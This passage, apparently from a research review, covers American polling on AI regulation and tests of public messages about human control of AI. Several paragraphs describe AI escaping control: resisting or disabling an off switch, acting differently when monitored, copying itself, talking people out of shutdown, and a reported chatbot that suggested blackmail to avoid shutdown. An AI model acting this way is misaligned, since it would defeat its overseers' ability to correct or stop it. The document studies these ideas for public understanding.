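| Trust in AI systems | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | – | 0.49 | – | 0.59 |

Each number is a standardised coefficient. It gives the difference in support, in standard deviations, between two people who are one standard deviation apart on that predictor and alike on the others. A standard deviation of support was about 1.6 points on the seven-point scale, so a person who saw one standard deviation more risk would support bans almost one point more strongly. All the coefficients are statistically significant except the one of 0.05.

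Once the analysis includes perceived risk, trust in companies no longer predicts opposition to bans. People who trust companies may see less danger and therefore less need for a ban. Or people who see little danger may have less reason to distrust the companies. Bullock and colleagues measured everything at one time and acknowledge that they could not test causes.

The measure of trust in companies averages three questions, one about creators' guaranteed control over AI, one about trusting companies in general, and one about whether creators put safety over profits. A person who thinks the engineers could control any AI but that their bosses won't let them would get a middling score. The results therefore can't show how much the belief in control alone affects support for regulation.

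By contrast, people who trusted government more were more supportive, after adjusting for their trust in companies and AI systems. The measure of trust in government included whether governments have the power to regulate AI, so people who think regulation can work seem to want more of it. Without the adjustment, the correlation between trust in government and support for either policy was close to zero, because people who trust the government also tend to trust AI companies.

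### What Americans wanted in 2026

By 2026 majorities of Americans wanted the government to do more about AI. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 adults from a panel that NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruits by random sampling. About 8 in 10 called human control of AI highly important, and Democrats and Republicans largely agreed. They differed more on whether AI is developing too fast, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans saying it is.

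People can call human control important without supporting a particular law. Respondents could call everything on the list important, and about as many called protecting workers important. The AI Policy Institute, which polls on AI and promotes its regulation, instead made people choose between policies. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports the results of its June survey of 1,007 likely voters, recruited from online panels that people join voluntarily.

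| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a temporary ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |

AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording of these options, which correspond closely to the policies that each belief might suggest. Under "no regulation", users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity, which someone who sees AI as a mere tool might want. Mandatory standards would require companies to prevent their models from helping to make bioweapons and "from evading human control". The ban would outlaw AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe.

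Very few voters wanted to rely only on punishing users. Support for the ban was 63% when the alternative was no regulation, but 21% when the alternative was standards. So at least about 42% of voters would accept a ban only to avoid having no rules. They may think standards can keep AI under control, or they may simply prefer the less drastic option.

### Sponsors and question wording

Two of the sponsors are campaigners with a stake in the results. In *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026), the AI Policy Institute promoted an earlier set of polls by saying that voters "want lawmakers to act". The Future of Life Institute titled its survey *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). It reported 73% support for strong regulation and 12% opposition, and called the public's preference "a clear mandate for policymakers and industry leaders".

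A sponsor can influence survey results through the wording of its questions without falsifying anything. In one survey statement, the AI Policy Institute first asserted that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI, then that Congress should address it. Eighty-four percent agreed, but a person who doubts the risk has no easy way to say so while agreeing that Congress should deal with serious risks. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) worded its questionnaire more evenly, attributing the fear of uncontrollable AI to some experts and then telling respondents that other experts disagree.

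A similar problem affects the most popular proposal in the AI Policy Institute's survey, a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, which 86% supported and 6% opposed. People could support it whether they trust the switch or fear that AI will resist it. The question also did not define the switch. The institute mentions several possibilities, including controlling access to specialised chips, withdrawing a model from users and cutting a data centre's power.

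Support for restrictive policies also depends on what people compare them with. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, which would amount to a ban until somebody can. Yet only 21% preferred the temporary ban to mandatory standards. That ban was broader, because it covered anything more powerful than today's AI, but the offer of an alternative probably explains much of the gap. The Sentience Institute's 63% in 2023 also came from a statement about a ban, with no alternative offered.

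Leaving out a middle answer can have a similar effect. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* notes that 49% of Americans thought AI development was too fast in 2023, while 72% in an AI Policy Institute poll that year wanted to slow it down. Another 30% of the AIMS respondents thought the pace was fine, and 19% were uncertain.

Hearing opponents' arguments reduces support, though not below half. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 89% favoured independent review of the most powerful systems before release. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 59% supported government testing for national security risks after reading that critics feared government influence over private companies and slower American development. The surveys asked about different proposals, so the critics' arguments may not explain the whole 30-point gap.

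Agreement bias seems to have had little effect on answers about regulation in the AIMS survey. The survey included both "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and the same statement with "oppose". On a seven-point scale, consistent answers to opposite statements add up to 8. The survey's averages, 4.90 and 3.40, add up to 8.30, which suggests that the bias raised agreement with each statement by only about 0.15 points.

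Polls by organisations that don't campaign on AI also find majorities for regulation, though smaller ones. In Rutgers' survey of 5,154 adults in the summer of 2026, 59% wanted strict regulation because of AI's potential risks and 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. The highest figures from polls sponsored by campaign groups exaggerate how firm the majority is.

### Support that survives reassuring beliefs

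Majority support for regulation would probably persist whichever of the three beliefs people held. The best evidence is a survey of 1,330 adult citizens in early 2026, reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026). Overall, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% said too much. The share saying too little was 83% among people who expected AI's impact on the country to be very negative, 57% among those who expected good and bad in equal measure, and 43% among those who expected a very positive impact.

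Optimism therefore goes with less demand for regulation but does not remove it. The most optimistic group was 7% of the sample, roughly 90 people, so the 43% could be off by about 10 points. Optimism also differs from confidence that AI can be controlled, but people who are sure AI will stay obedient have no obvious reason to want less regulation than people who expect it to greatly benefit the country.

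In the Rutgers survey, Republicans and Democrats differed more in their confidence in AI than in their support for regulating it. Fifty-six percent of Republicans and 44% of Democrats were confident that AI would act in the public interest, while 57% of Republicans and 62% of Democrats wanted strict regulation.

The AI Policy Institute found that 78% of likely voters chose mandatory standards over no regulation, and the survey by Eom and colleagues found that 41.5% of Americans think AI can only do what humans tell it to (the "just code" belief). Together, these results give a rough lower limit on how many people hold that belief and also want mandatory standards. Even if all of the 22% who did not choose standards held the belief, about 20% of Americans would both hold it and want standards, which is nearly half of the believers. But the samples differ, and if real support for standards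 were closer to 59%, the same arithmetic would allow almost every believer to oppose them.

People also want regulation for reasons unrelated to whether AI can outthink its makers or resist shutdown. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) recorded 1,087 Americans answering open-ended questions aloud. Their most common worries were lack of regulation, job losses and misinformation. A truck driver who expects to lose his job to self-driving trucks has a reason to want rules even if their owners have full control of them.

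The three beliefs may affect which rules people want more than whether they want regulation. A ban looks excessive if standards can keep AI under control, but standards for building superhuman AI look useless if nobody can control it. In Bryson Gillette's survey, high scorers were more opposed than low scorers to developing superhuman AI now, although both groups wanted heavy regulation. A proper test would require asking the same people whether they think advanced AI can be controlled and whether they prefer standards or a ban.

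Beliefs about AI's danger also have little effect on how much priority voters give it. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely but put two other issues first.

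## Messages that stress human control of AI

Some communicators think talk of an AI takeover makes people afraid of the wrong thing. They want the public to see AI as a technology that people design, sell and use, so that when it causes harm, people ask who made the decisions behind it and which rules could have prevented the harm.

The FrameWorks Institute set out this aim in 2021, in a brief it wrote in partnership with a MacArthur Foundation programme. The institute objected to the assumption that technology is "working its way toward a takeover of humankind", because it thought such ideas made it harder for activists to show how AI worsens discrimination. One of its examples is software that police use to decide where to patrol. The software relies on past arrests, which are more common where officers have patrolled most heavily, often in Black neighbourhoods, so it directs still more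 officers there. People who expect AI to rebel may miss this kind of harm, which doesn't require an AI with a will of its own.

The FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a toolkit for campaigners, rejects the popular storylines of AI as inevitable progress and AI as an autonomous threat to humanity. It argues that both hide the fact that AI is "a human-made system embedded in existing power structures." If AI's effects result from human choices, voters can demand better ones.

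The researcher Dominik Schlienger similarly argues in the University of the Arts Helsinki's *AI does not threaten the world, but humans do* that calling machines conscious and autonomous "obscures human action". An article from The Conversation (2026) argues that misleading metaphors create hype, fear and a false sense of inevitability, which weaken regulation and accountability. Bender (2026) objects to the term "AI" itself, arguing that selling chess programs, translators and chatbots under one name creates the illusion of a single thing that can learn flexibly.

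Hosea and Haned, writing for the Operational Research Society, want people to stop talking about AI as if it were alive. They describe what AI tools execute as "just sequences of code and statistical predictions". Such messages can go too far when phrases like "just sequences of code" encourage people to believe that programmers wrote everything AI does. People can accept that humans are responsible for AI without believing this.

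### What FrameWorks recommends

The FrameWorks Institute's 2026 report recommends several frames, or ways of presenting an issue, such as a definition, a metaphor or an example. It advises communicators to begin by defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data. The definition is meant to replace the picture of an intelligent being with one of a technology that depends on data, so that people are ready to hear that the data can be biased. The institute concedes that the definition leaves out technical detail, which communicators can add later. The definition also gives little idea of what AI can do. For example, people would not guess from it that a system that learned from patterns in data can write software.

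The institute recommends telling people that AI isn't aware or conscious as humans are, but only after giving the definition. It also recommends saying that AI can process information at a level no human could reach, so the message doesn't present humans as superior in every way. The frame therefore gives little support to the belief that makers must be smarter than what they make. It comes closer to the belief that control is guaranteed, because the institute says it helps people see AI as "something humans control".

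A third recommendation is to describe the people involved at every stage, from those who choose the data to those who interpret the results and use them. That description is accurate for a risk score that a social worker reads before making a decision. It is less accurate when software turns a model's output directly into actions, because people may not see the output first.

The other recommendations are mostly about injustice. They include explaining that data reflect an unequal society, saying that AI "echoes" and "amplifies" that society's biases, pointing out how few companies control the technology, giving real examples, and appealing to justice. The toolkit also warns against metaphors that imply AI "thinks," "decides," or "knows" by itself.

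### How well the tests support the advice

The FrameWorks Institute reports in its methods supplement that 8,255 people took part in this research between December 2022 and August 2024. Besides running the three survey experiments and the pilot survey, the institute interviewed 100 people individually before and after showing them a message, and held six focus groups of six people each. But these add up to 8,253 people, and elsewhere in the supplement the institute dates the start of the experiments to July 2022.

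The experiments provide the strongest evidence because they had control groups. The supplement charts the differences between the groups, with answers converted to a scale from 0 (strong disagreement) to 100 (strong agreement).

| Message | Belief measured | Difference from no message |
|---|---|---|
| Human involvement, two versions | AI doesn't need humans | −4.42 and −6.23 |
| AI amplifies bias | AI is unbiased | −3.99 |
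| AI amplifies bias | Biased AI causes harm | +3.57 |
| AI echoes bias | Biased generative AI causes harm | +1.75 |
| AI echoes bias and the interests of the powerful | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.50 |

The supplement labels these as percentage changes, which probably means points on the 100-point scale. If so, the messages about human involvement moved people by a quarter to two-fifths of one step on the original seven-step scale, for instance from "neutral" towards "somewhat disagree". One of the two effects was statistically significant, and the other passed only a looser test of significance.

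The final experiment compared 14 messages with a single control group, and the supplement mentions no correction for multiple comparisons. If none of the messages worked, an average of 0.7 would pass the usual 5% test on any one belief by chance. A chance result is less likely here because both versions of the human-involvement message moved answers in the predicted direction. But readers saw the claim that "AI doesn't work without the people who design, test, and use it" before answering whether AI needs people, so they could have repeated what they had just read. They could also accept that AI needs people and still doubt that people can control it, just as a company needs employees who may have no say in what it does.

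Both versions also included the pattern-finding definition and the statement that AI isn't conscious, so the experiment can't show which part changed people's answers. The institute tested the definition separately, with and without the statement about consciousness, and asked those participants whether AI can develop a consciousness, but the supplement's charts don't include the results. The institute claims that these definitions correct misconceptions about consciousness, citing its preliminary testing, which had no control group. In the pilot, 21% of participants said a definition had changed their understanding of AI. The institute also found that a definition alone did not seem enough to teach people that AI can be biased.

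The evidence that these messages build support for regulation is even weaker. According to the toolkit, presenting AI as an issue of power "increases support for regulation and oversight". The experiments asked about policies such as letting citizens sue companies over harmful AI, but none of the supplement's charts shows an effect on support for them. In the interviews, some people suggested stricter regulation of the industry after reading about power. This shows that the message can make people think of regulation, but not that it persuades those who oppose it.

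### Whether an AI without consciousness can escape control

In the institute's focus groups and interviews, some participants argued that AI thinks for itself and could one day "take over". When they then read that AI isn't conscious, they seemed reassured and began to talk about it as a technology that people can control. The institute doesn't say how many reacted this way, but it could have been at most 86 people, because the first 50 interviews tested only metaphors that did not mention consciousness. There was no comparison group, and people in a discussion may go along with a statement that the organiser shows them.

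Even if the reassurance was real, it rested on a poor argument. The participants seem to have reasoned that AI is harmless because it would have to want power before it could take over, and only a conscious being can want anything. But a chess program protects its king without feeling fear, because its calculations favour moves that avoid losing. Omohundro's argument that a superintelligence would probably disable its off switch likewise requires only that the system have an objective, not feelings.

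*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of possible routes to catastrophe, defines agency as the way a deployed system selects and carries out actions in pursuit of a task. On that definition, agency doesn't require consciousness. The analysis also treats autonomy as a property of the whole deployment, not just the model. The same model has little autonomy if a person approves everything it does and much more if it can run programs and spend money unsupervised. Its makers have less control in the second case, even though the model is no more conscious.

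*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a more specific danger, that a system could tell when people are monitoring it and behave differently when they aren't. Its developers might test it, see only good behaviour and release it. They could make this mistake whether or not the system has any inner experience. Some of the podcast guests in *Why They Disagree* thought that AI was more dangerous because it differs from human minds, as people could fail to foresee its goals or methods.

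There is one argument that AI would be safer without consciousness. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) points out that an AI that believed itself conscious might also believe it was what philosophers call a utility monster, a being whose wellbeing matters far more than everyone else's. Such an AI could conclude that it was morally right to favour AI in every conflict, even if that meant killing all humans. An AI with proof that it wasn't conscious would have no reason to think this. However, the institute's message only asserts that AI isn't conscious, without proving it. Such a proof would also remove only one possible motive, and the paper accepts that alignment and safety problems would remain.

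*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* may explain why the participants found the message so reassuring. In its experiments, describing an AI as sentient increased its perceived autonomy more than describing it as autonomous increased its perceived sentience. People who assume that feeling and acting independently go together may take "it isn't conscious" to mean "it does only what we tell it".

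The FrameWorks Institute acknowledges a different drawback of its message. People who hear that AI works with data and lacks human failings may conclude that it is objective and free of error. The institute recommends also explaining how people and biased data shape AI. This is a sensible way to correct misplaced trust in AI's accuracy, but it doesn't correct misplaced trust in human control and may strengthen it.

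None of the institute's 2026 documents answers the objection that an unconscious AI could still escape control. The toolkit comes closest with its claim that separating AI from human thinking "reduces fatalism and fear and opens space for accountability and governance". Fatalism may well discourage people from demanding regulation, but fear may have a different effect. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey, the people who saw the most risk in AI were also the most supportive of slowing it down and of bans. A message that calms people could therefore reduce support for those policies. The institute's own experiments can't show whether it does, because their policy questions were about matters such as data, bias and company audits, not about keeping advanced AI under control.

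Campaigners could still emphasize human responsibility without promising human control. They could say, for example, that people decide how much an AI system may do unsupervised and can decide badly. FrameWorks did not test a message like this.

### Videos about machines, tools and companions

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, researchers at Princeton and Stanford report two experiments that better test whether explaining AI as a machine changes what people believe about it. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 Americans without specialist knowledge to watch one of three videos, each under five minutes long, or no video. The machine video explained how a language model predicts the next word. The tool video showed everyday uses, such as summarising a text, and the companion video presented models as social partners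 that might connect with people. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired.

The machine and tool videos did not change these beliefs compared with no video, but the companion video did. Its viewers gave an average rating of 2.76, against 2.40 for everyone else. In August 2025 the researchers repeated the test on 604 new people, using ten of the capacities, and the companion video again raised the ratings.

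One possible reason the machine video didn't lower ratings of emotions and bodily feelings is that they were already very low. That can't explain why learning about word prediction didn't reduce ratings of cognitive capacities, which were 4.47 among people who hadn't seen the companion video and so had plenty of room to fall. However, the experiment might have missed a small effect, because the researchers chose the sample size to detect a difference of about half a standard deviation.

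These results cast some doubt on the idea that explaining AI as computation makes people see less of a mind in it. The FrameWorks Institute's advice could still be right, because its recommended message includes a plain denial that AI is conscious, which may work better than an explanation. The results also suggest that presenting AI as a friend changes beliefs more easily than explanations can reverse the change.

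The machine and tool videos made people more confident that they could get language models to do what they wanted. Average confidence was 4.70 without a video, 5.15 after the machine video and 5.39 after the tool video. People who watched the machine video also felt more positive about language models than people who watched nothing. The researchers did not ask about controlling a superintelligence, which is very different from getting a useful summary from a chatbot. But a lesson on how AI works can evidently make people feel more in control without changing what they think AI can do.

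In the second experiment, people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. They gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, whichever video they had watched. The machine video made a difference only when Theta contradicted itself. In those cases, people who had watched that video agreed with Theta 57% of the time, compared with 62% for all participants. The researchers did not measure how long any of these effects lasted.

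### Whether human-like wording hides who is responsible

The best test so far found little sign that human-like language such as "thinks" and "decides" makes people see AI as independent and lose sight of the companies behind it. The toolkit's warning against such words assumes that it does. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, researchers gave 718 Americans seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems, written with or without human-like wording. Where one version stated that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", the other had "the mechanisms behind them".

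The wording made no substantial difference to whom people held responsible for harm or to how much they worried about losing control of AI. A statistical analysis that can provide evidence for the absence of an effect supported either no effect or a small one. Another 97 people who read articles about AI's dangers shifted their views considerably, which suggests that such views can change. A single sitting can't rule out that human-like wording matters after years of exposure.

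Wording seems to affect trust just as little. Inie and Druga (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, showed 954 people descriptions of fictional AI products and found that human-like language made participants no more likely to trust the products overall.

Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, come closest to supporting the toolkit's warning. They asked 122 American students about "Dr. A.I.", a system whose dangerous health advice had put people in hospital. In one version Dr. A.I. "made an error", while the other presented it as the company's instrument. In a statistical model that accounted for students' experience with AI, the first version reduced the blame on the company. But the company's unadjusted average responsibility score was slightly higher when Dr. A.I. made the error (72 out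 of 100) than when it was an instrument (69). Because the result depends so much on the method of analysis, the study needs repeating with more people.

Human-like language can also move blame towards developers. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) described an AI system to some people as an artist's tool and to others as an artist. The second group held the human artist less responsible and the technologist who created the learning algorithm more responsible. Campaigners who want companies to answer for their products might welcome that shift.

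Working with AI doesn't necessarily make people feel less responsible either. In the first of four studies in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), 302 people considered a case of discrimination in a team that processed bank loans. They rated their own responsibility at 48 out of 100 when their teammate was an AI and 41 when it was a human.

### Whether fear of a takeover distracts from other harms

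Campaigners who play down the risk of an AI takeover often assume that people's concern is limited, so fear of extinction leaves less for biased software or lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three University of Zurich experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none.

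The headlines about catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capability to cause one by only about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and they did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. The only sign of reduced concern came in the second experiment, where readers of those headlines rated the expected impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and it did not appear in the third and largest experiment.

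The experiments measured individuals' worries, so they can't show whether stories about a takeover displace front-page stories about biased software, or whether legislators who hold a hearing on extinction skip one on policing. Campaigners may be right that the issues compete for attention in these ways. But the evidence gives them little reason to think they must calm fears of a takeover before people will care about discrimination.

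## Messages that AI can surpass and escape its makers

Other communicators think that fear of losing control of AI is justified and that too few people feel it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes how these communicators recruit people who already have large audiences. All the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026, while one video it paid another channel to make got 1.6 million. The newspaper reports that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. But many of the movement's analogies are about whether such a danger is possible, not how soon it will come.

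View counts measure how many people watched a message, not whether it changed their minds, and exaggeration can raise them. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid a shutdown. Few people watched until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a change based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. The video then got 10 million views.

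### Chess programs, children and gorillas

AISafety.info, a project that writes introductions to AI safety, argues that people build bulldozers that are stronger than they are and aeroplanes that are faster, so they could also build machines that are better at solving problems. Like the crane and the telescope, these machines show that a product can exceed its maker. But someone can reply that intelligence is a special case. Engineers design bulldozers with their intelligence, not their muscles, so a bulldozer doesn't show that people can use intelligence to make something more intelligent.

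Chess programs are a better answer to that reply, as Samuel's checkers program was earlier, because their programmers used thought to make something that out-thought them at chess. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) extends the comparison beyond games, arguing that people increasingly lose games to AI and might lose out in the real world too if AI became as good at navigating it. It is very uncertain whether AI will. A chess program exceeds its programmer in one skill, under fixed rules. It has no desires and does not resist being closed, even when it is winning.

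Children who outdo their parents have general ability and aims of their own, which chess programs lack. Parents also produce a child's mind without knowing how a brain works, which counts against the idea that makers must understand an ability before they can create it. However, parents pass on a design that evolved over millions of years, rather than designing a brain as engineers design a machine, and even a brilliant child stays within the human range. The comparison may also reassure people whom a campaigner wants to warn, since most parents lose control of their grown children and come to no harm.

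To show what a much larger gap in intelligence might mean, some communicators compare people with other apes. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this "the gorilla problem" in his book *Human Compatible*. The ancestors of gorillas also gave rise to humans, and the future of gorillas now depends on humans. The comparison shows how badly a less intelligent species can fare, even when the more intelligent one bears it no ill will. But AI developers choose what their systems learn, test them and decide whether to produce them at all. The ancestors of gorillas had no such control over humans, so the comparison is little help in judging how much control a deliberate maker can keep.

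AISafety.info also gives reasons that don't depend on analogies. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, but a computer can be as big as a warehouse. Signals in a computer can travel millions of times faster than signals in a brain, and a developer can run a huge number of copies of a trained model. Evolution cannot plan ahead, and humans were the first generally intelligent design that worked, so there is no reason to expect them to be close to the best possible one. These points show that human intelligence is unlikely to be a natural limit, but they don't show on their own that people know how to exceed it.

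### "Grown", not built

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answer the "just code" belief by arguing that developers grow an AI instead of crafting it. Developers set up the training but do not choose the individual numbers that determine what the model does, just as a gardener prepares the soil and waters the seed but does not place each leaf.

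The comparison corrects the idea that AI "will only do as programed". It also helps correct the related belief that a programmer can fix a misbehaving AI for good by finding the faulty line of code. Developers can only retrain and retest a trained model, so the fault may reappear in a conversation nobody tested.

"Grown" can mislead in other ways. It may suggest that an AI is alive, or that it develops by itself once planted. It also understates what developers can do, since a gardener can't turn a tomato plant into an oak, but developers can train a model to write in a different style or refuse certain requests. The word does remove one reason for confidence in AI, but being grown doesn't make something dangerous. Farmers safely grew wheat for thousands of years before anyone understood genetics.

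To convince people that AI could escape its makers, communicators have to explain why a machine without feelings would act against people's wishes. Wilson, who wants a mass movement for AI safety, often heard from friends and relatives that AI is "just a machine" and has no desires that could make it malicious. Two explanations seemed to persuade them. The first was that AI systems can pursue goals too literally, as when a program trained not to lose at Tetris paused the game forever just before losing. The second, which resembles Omohundro's argument about the off switch, was that very different goals can lead to the same intermediate steps. Even an AI designing a nuclear power station would benefit from more computing power and from staying switched on.

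The Tetris program was real but harmless, and the power station designer is a thought experiment. Neither example shows that developers would fail to make a capable system accept shutdown.

### Hinton's answers to the off switch

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop the neural networks behind today's AI, has used several comparisons to respond to people who think control is guaranteed. Nolan, in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, reports his advice to think of AI as a cub that might want to kill its owner when it grows up. The comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks AI will stay safe because it is harmless now. But people know what tiger cubs turn into because they have seen adult tigers, and nobody has seen a superintelligence. Tigers are also less intelligent than people, who manage to keep them in zoos, so the cub illustrates growing strength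 but not the difficulty of controlling something that can outwit its keeper.

In an interview quoted in *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, Hinton asked how many examples the interviewer knew of a much smarter thing being controlled by a much less smart thing, and the interviewer answered, "Zero." Yet Hinton himself gave an example at a conference in August 2025, according to *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025). He said that a baby controls its mother, and that this is the only model we have of a less smart thing controlling a smarter one. He concluded that developers should give AI maternal instincts.

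A baby can get its mother out of bed, but it can't correct her mistakes or stop her from doing something dangerous. Its influence depends on her caring about it. Evolution gave mothers that care, but developers would have to find a reliable way to give it to AI. The comparison offers a different kind of reassurance from the off switch, because it suggests that people could be safe without being in control.

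There are also everyday exceptions to "zero". Company owners often direct employees who are cleverer than they are, because they control the salaries and can call on the law. But the difference in intelligence is small, and the people who enforce the law are about as clever as the employees. A superintelligence would be far cleverer than both the people trying to direct it and the people enforcing the law.

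Hinton's most direct answer to "why not unplug it?" is that AI could talk people out of doing so. *Rogue AI will learn to 'manipulate people'* (Hogg, 2023) reported an early version of this answer. *Thoughts on Hinton* quotes another, in which Hinton says that Donald Trump did not invade the US Capitol himself but persuaded other people to. This identifies a real gap in the belief, because a switch works only if somebody is willing to use it. But the example may make persuasion look easier than it is, since Trump was speaking to supporters who already trusted him, whereas an AI might have to persuade engineers whose job is to watch for manipulation.

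Switching off one computer might also not be enough because, as AISafety.info notes, an AI could copy itself as easily as a person copies files. Computer viruses already spread this way, but they are small and run on almost any machine. The most capable models need a lot of specialised hardware, so people would have fewer places to search for copies.

Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-2026 Hinton was asking what kind of "beings" people are creating. The FrameWorks Institute advises against such language. Hinton's argument about control doesn't depend on it, since an AI could resist shutdown without being conscious.

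### Tests of the messages

Few researchers have tested messages about AI escaping its makers against a proper comparison group. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes an early study by the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that warns about threats to human survival. Ten groups of 50 American or Dutch participants each read or watched a different news item or video. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. The study had no control group, so part of the rise could have come from participants guessing what the researchers hoped to find.

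AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports an informal poll from 2024 in which each participant read one of eleven arguments. Ten argued that AI might threaten humanity, and the other, a control, argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. The ten raised people's estimates of the chance of disaster by about 1.3 percentage points on average. Across all eleven, 20% of participants raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% did not change them.

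The dummy was among the least effective messages at raising estimates, but participants rated it the third most compelling. Ratings of how compelling a message is may therefore be a poor guide to whether it changes people's minds.

The most effective arguments were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as through dangerous tools or the speed of change. Arguments that AI could become a second, superior species or competently pursue the wrong goals came next. The argument that AI systems are black boxes, which resembles the claim that developers grow them, was among the least effective. That fits the idea that calling AI "grown" does not by itself give people a reason to worry. But fewer than 50 people read each argument in the main poll, so some of the ranking may be due to chance.

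The poll also suggests that messages are less persuasive when people see counterarguments. In a small first round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them.

Opposing arguments did not have that effect at a Harvard book event in March 2026, where Soares gave a short talk and the physicist Greg Kestin then put common objections to him. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees gave before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. It rose by 12 points among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject and fell by 4 points among the ten who called themselves experts.

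The objections may have done less damage than a printed list did because Soares could answer them in person. But the study had no control group, and the speaker was also one of its authors. The audience had chosen to come, and 93% already agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It probably included few people who were sure that makers can always control what they make.

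Wilson's pilot study seems to show a much larger effect. A hundred Americans, 20 of them Wilson's friends and relatives, each read one of four short texts, and 79% said it had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks. But Wilson asked about the text's effect only afterwards, and there was no comparison group without a text. People may overstate such a change to be polite, or because they think one is expected.

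Wilson assigned the texts at random, so their effects can be compared, but each text had only 25 readers. A story about gradually losing control did best. The explanation of literal goals and intermediate steps, which Wilson had found effective in conversations with friends, did worst. The differences were not statistically significant. If they are real, the explanation may have convinced friends because they could ask questions, or Wilson may have misjudged how well it had worked.

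Travis M.'s *Study Report* describes a larger randomised comparison within the October 2025 survey about 16 AI problems. About 200 participants read only a one-sentence definition of each problem, and about 200 others also read a longer explanation. The explanation of superintelligence described an AI that is better than the best human at everything, has perhaps a billion copies and has a reason to prevent anyone from stopping it.

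The longer explanations raised concern by an average of only 0.14 points on a scale from 0 to 4, which was not statistically significant. That average covers all 16 problems, so it could hide a larger effect for superintelligence. Even the short definition described an AI that drastically surpasses people and gains the power to shape civilisation, so the study tested the effect of adding detail to this claim, not the effect of the claim itself. Travis M. suggests that participants may have had settled views, as 74% said they had at least moderate knowledge of AI.

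Hoes and Gilardi's randomised experiments give the best estimate of the effect of warnings compared with no message. Headlines about catastrophe had only a small effect, but they were general warnings and did not respond to any of the three beliefs. Rethink Priorities does not appear to have published the test of corrections that it proposed in 2023.

These studies measured concern or estimates of danger, not whether people still believed that makers must be smarter than what they make, that AI is "just code" or that somebody can always switch it off. Concern and estimates of danger can change while those beliefs stay the same. None of the studies questioned people again weeks later. Otto cites earlier research suggesting that about half of such effects tend to last, but that figure did not come from the Observatory's participants.

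Repeated surveys show a larger change in the public as a whole. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that more Americans now name AI, without prompting, among the three most likely causes of human extinction. The share rose from 7% in December 2022 to 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% later in 2026. Each survey had about 300 participants from an online recruitment platform, so the percentages are approximate, but sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the last increase. The Observatory suspects that faster progress in AI and a summer of news about rogue systems caused it. If so, events may have raised awareness more than any campaigner's analogy did.

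### Company leaders and a real incident

Focus groups also suggest that events persuade people better than warnings do. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, held in July and August 2026, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they reacted to each part of a message.

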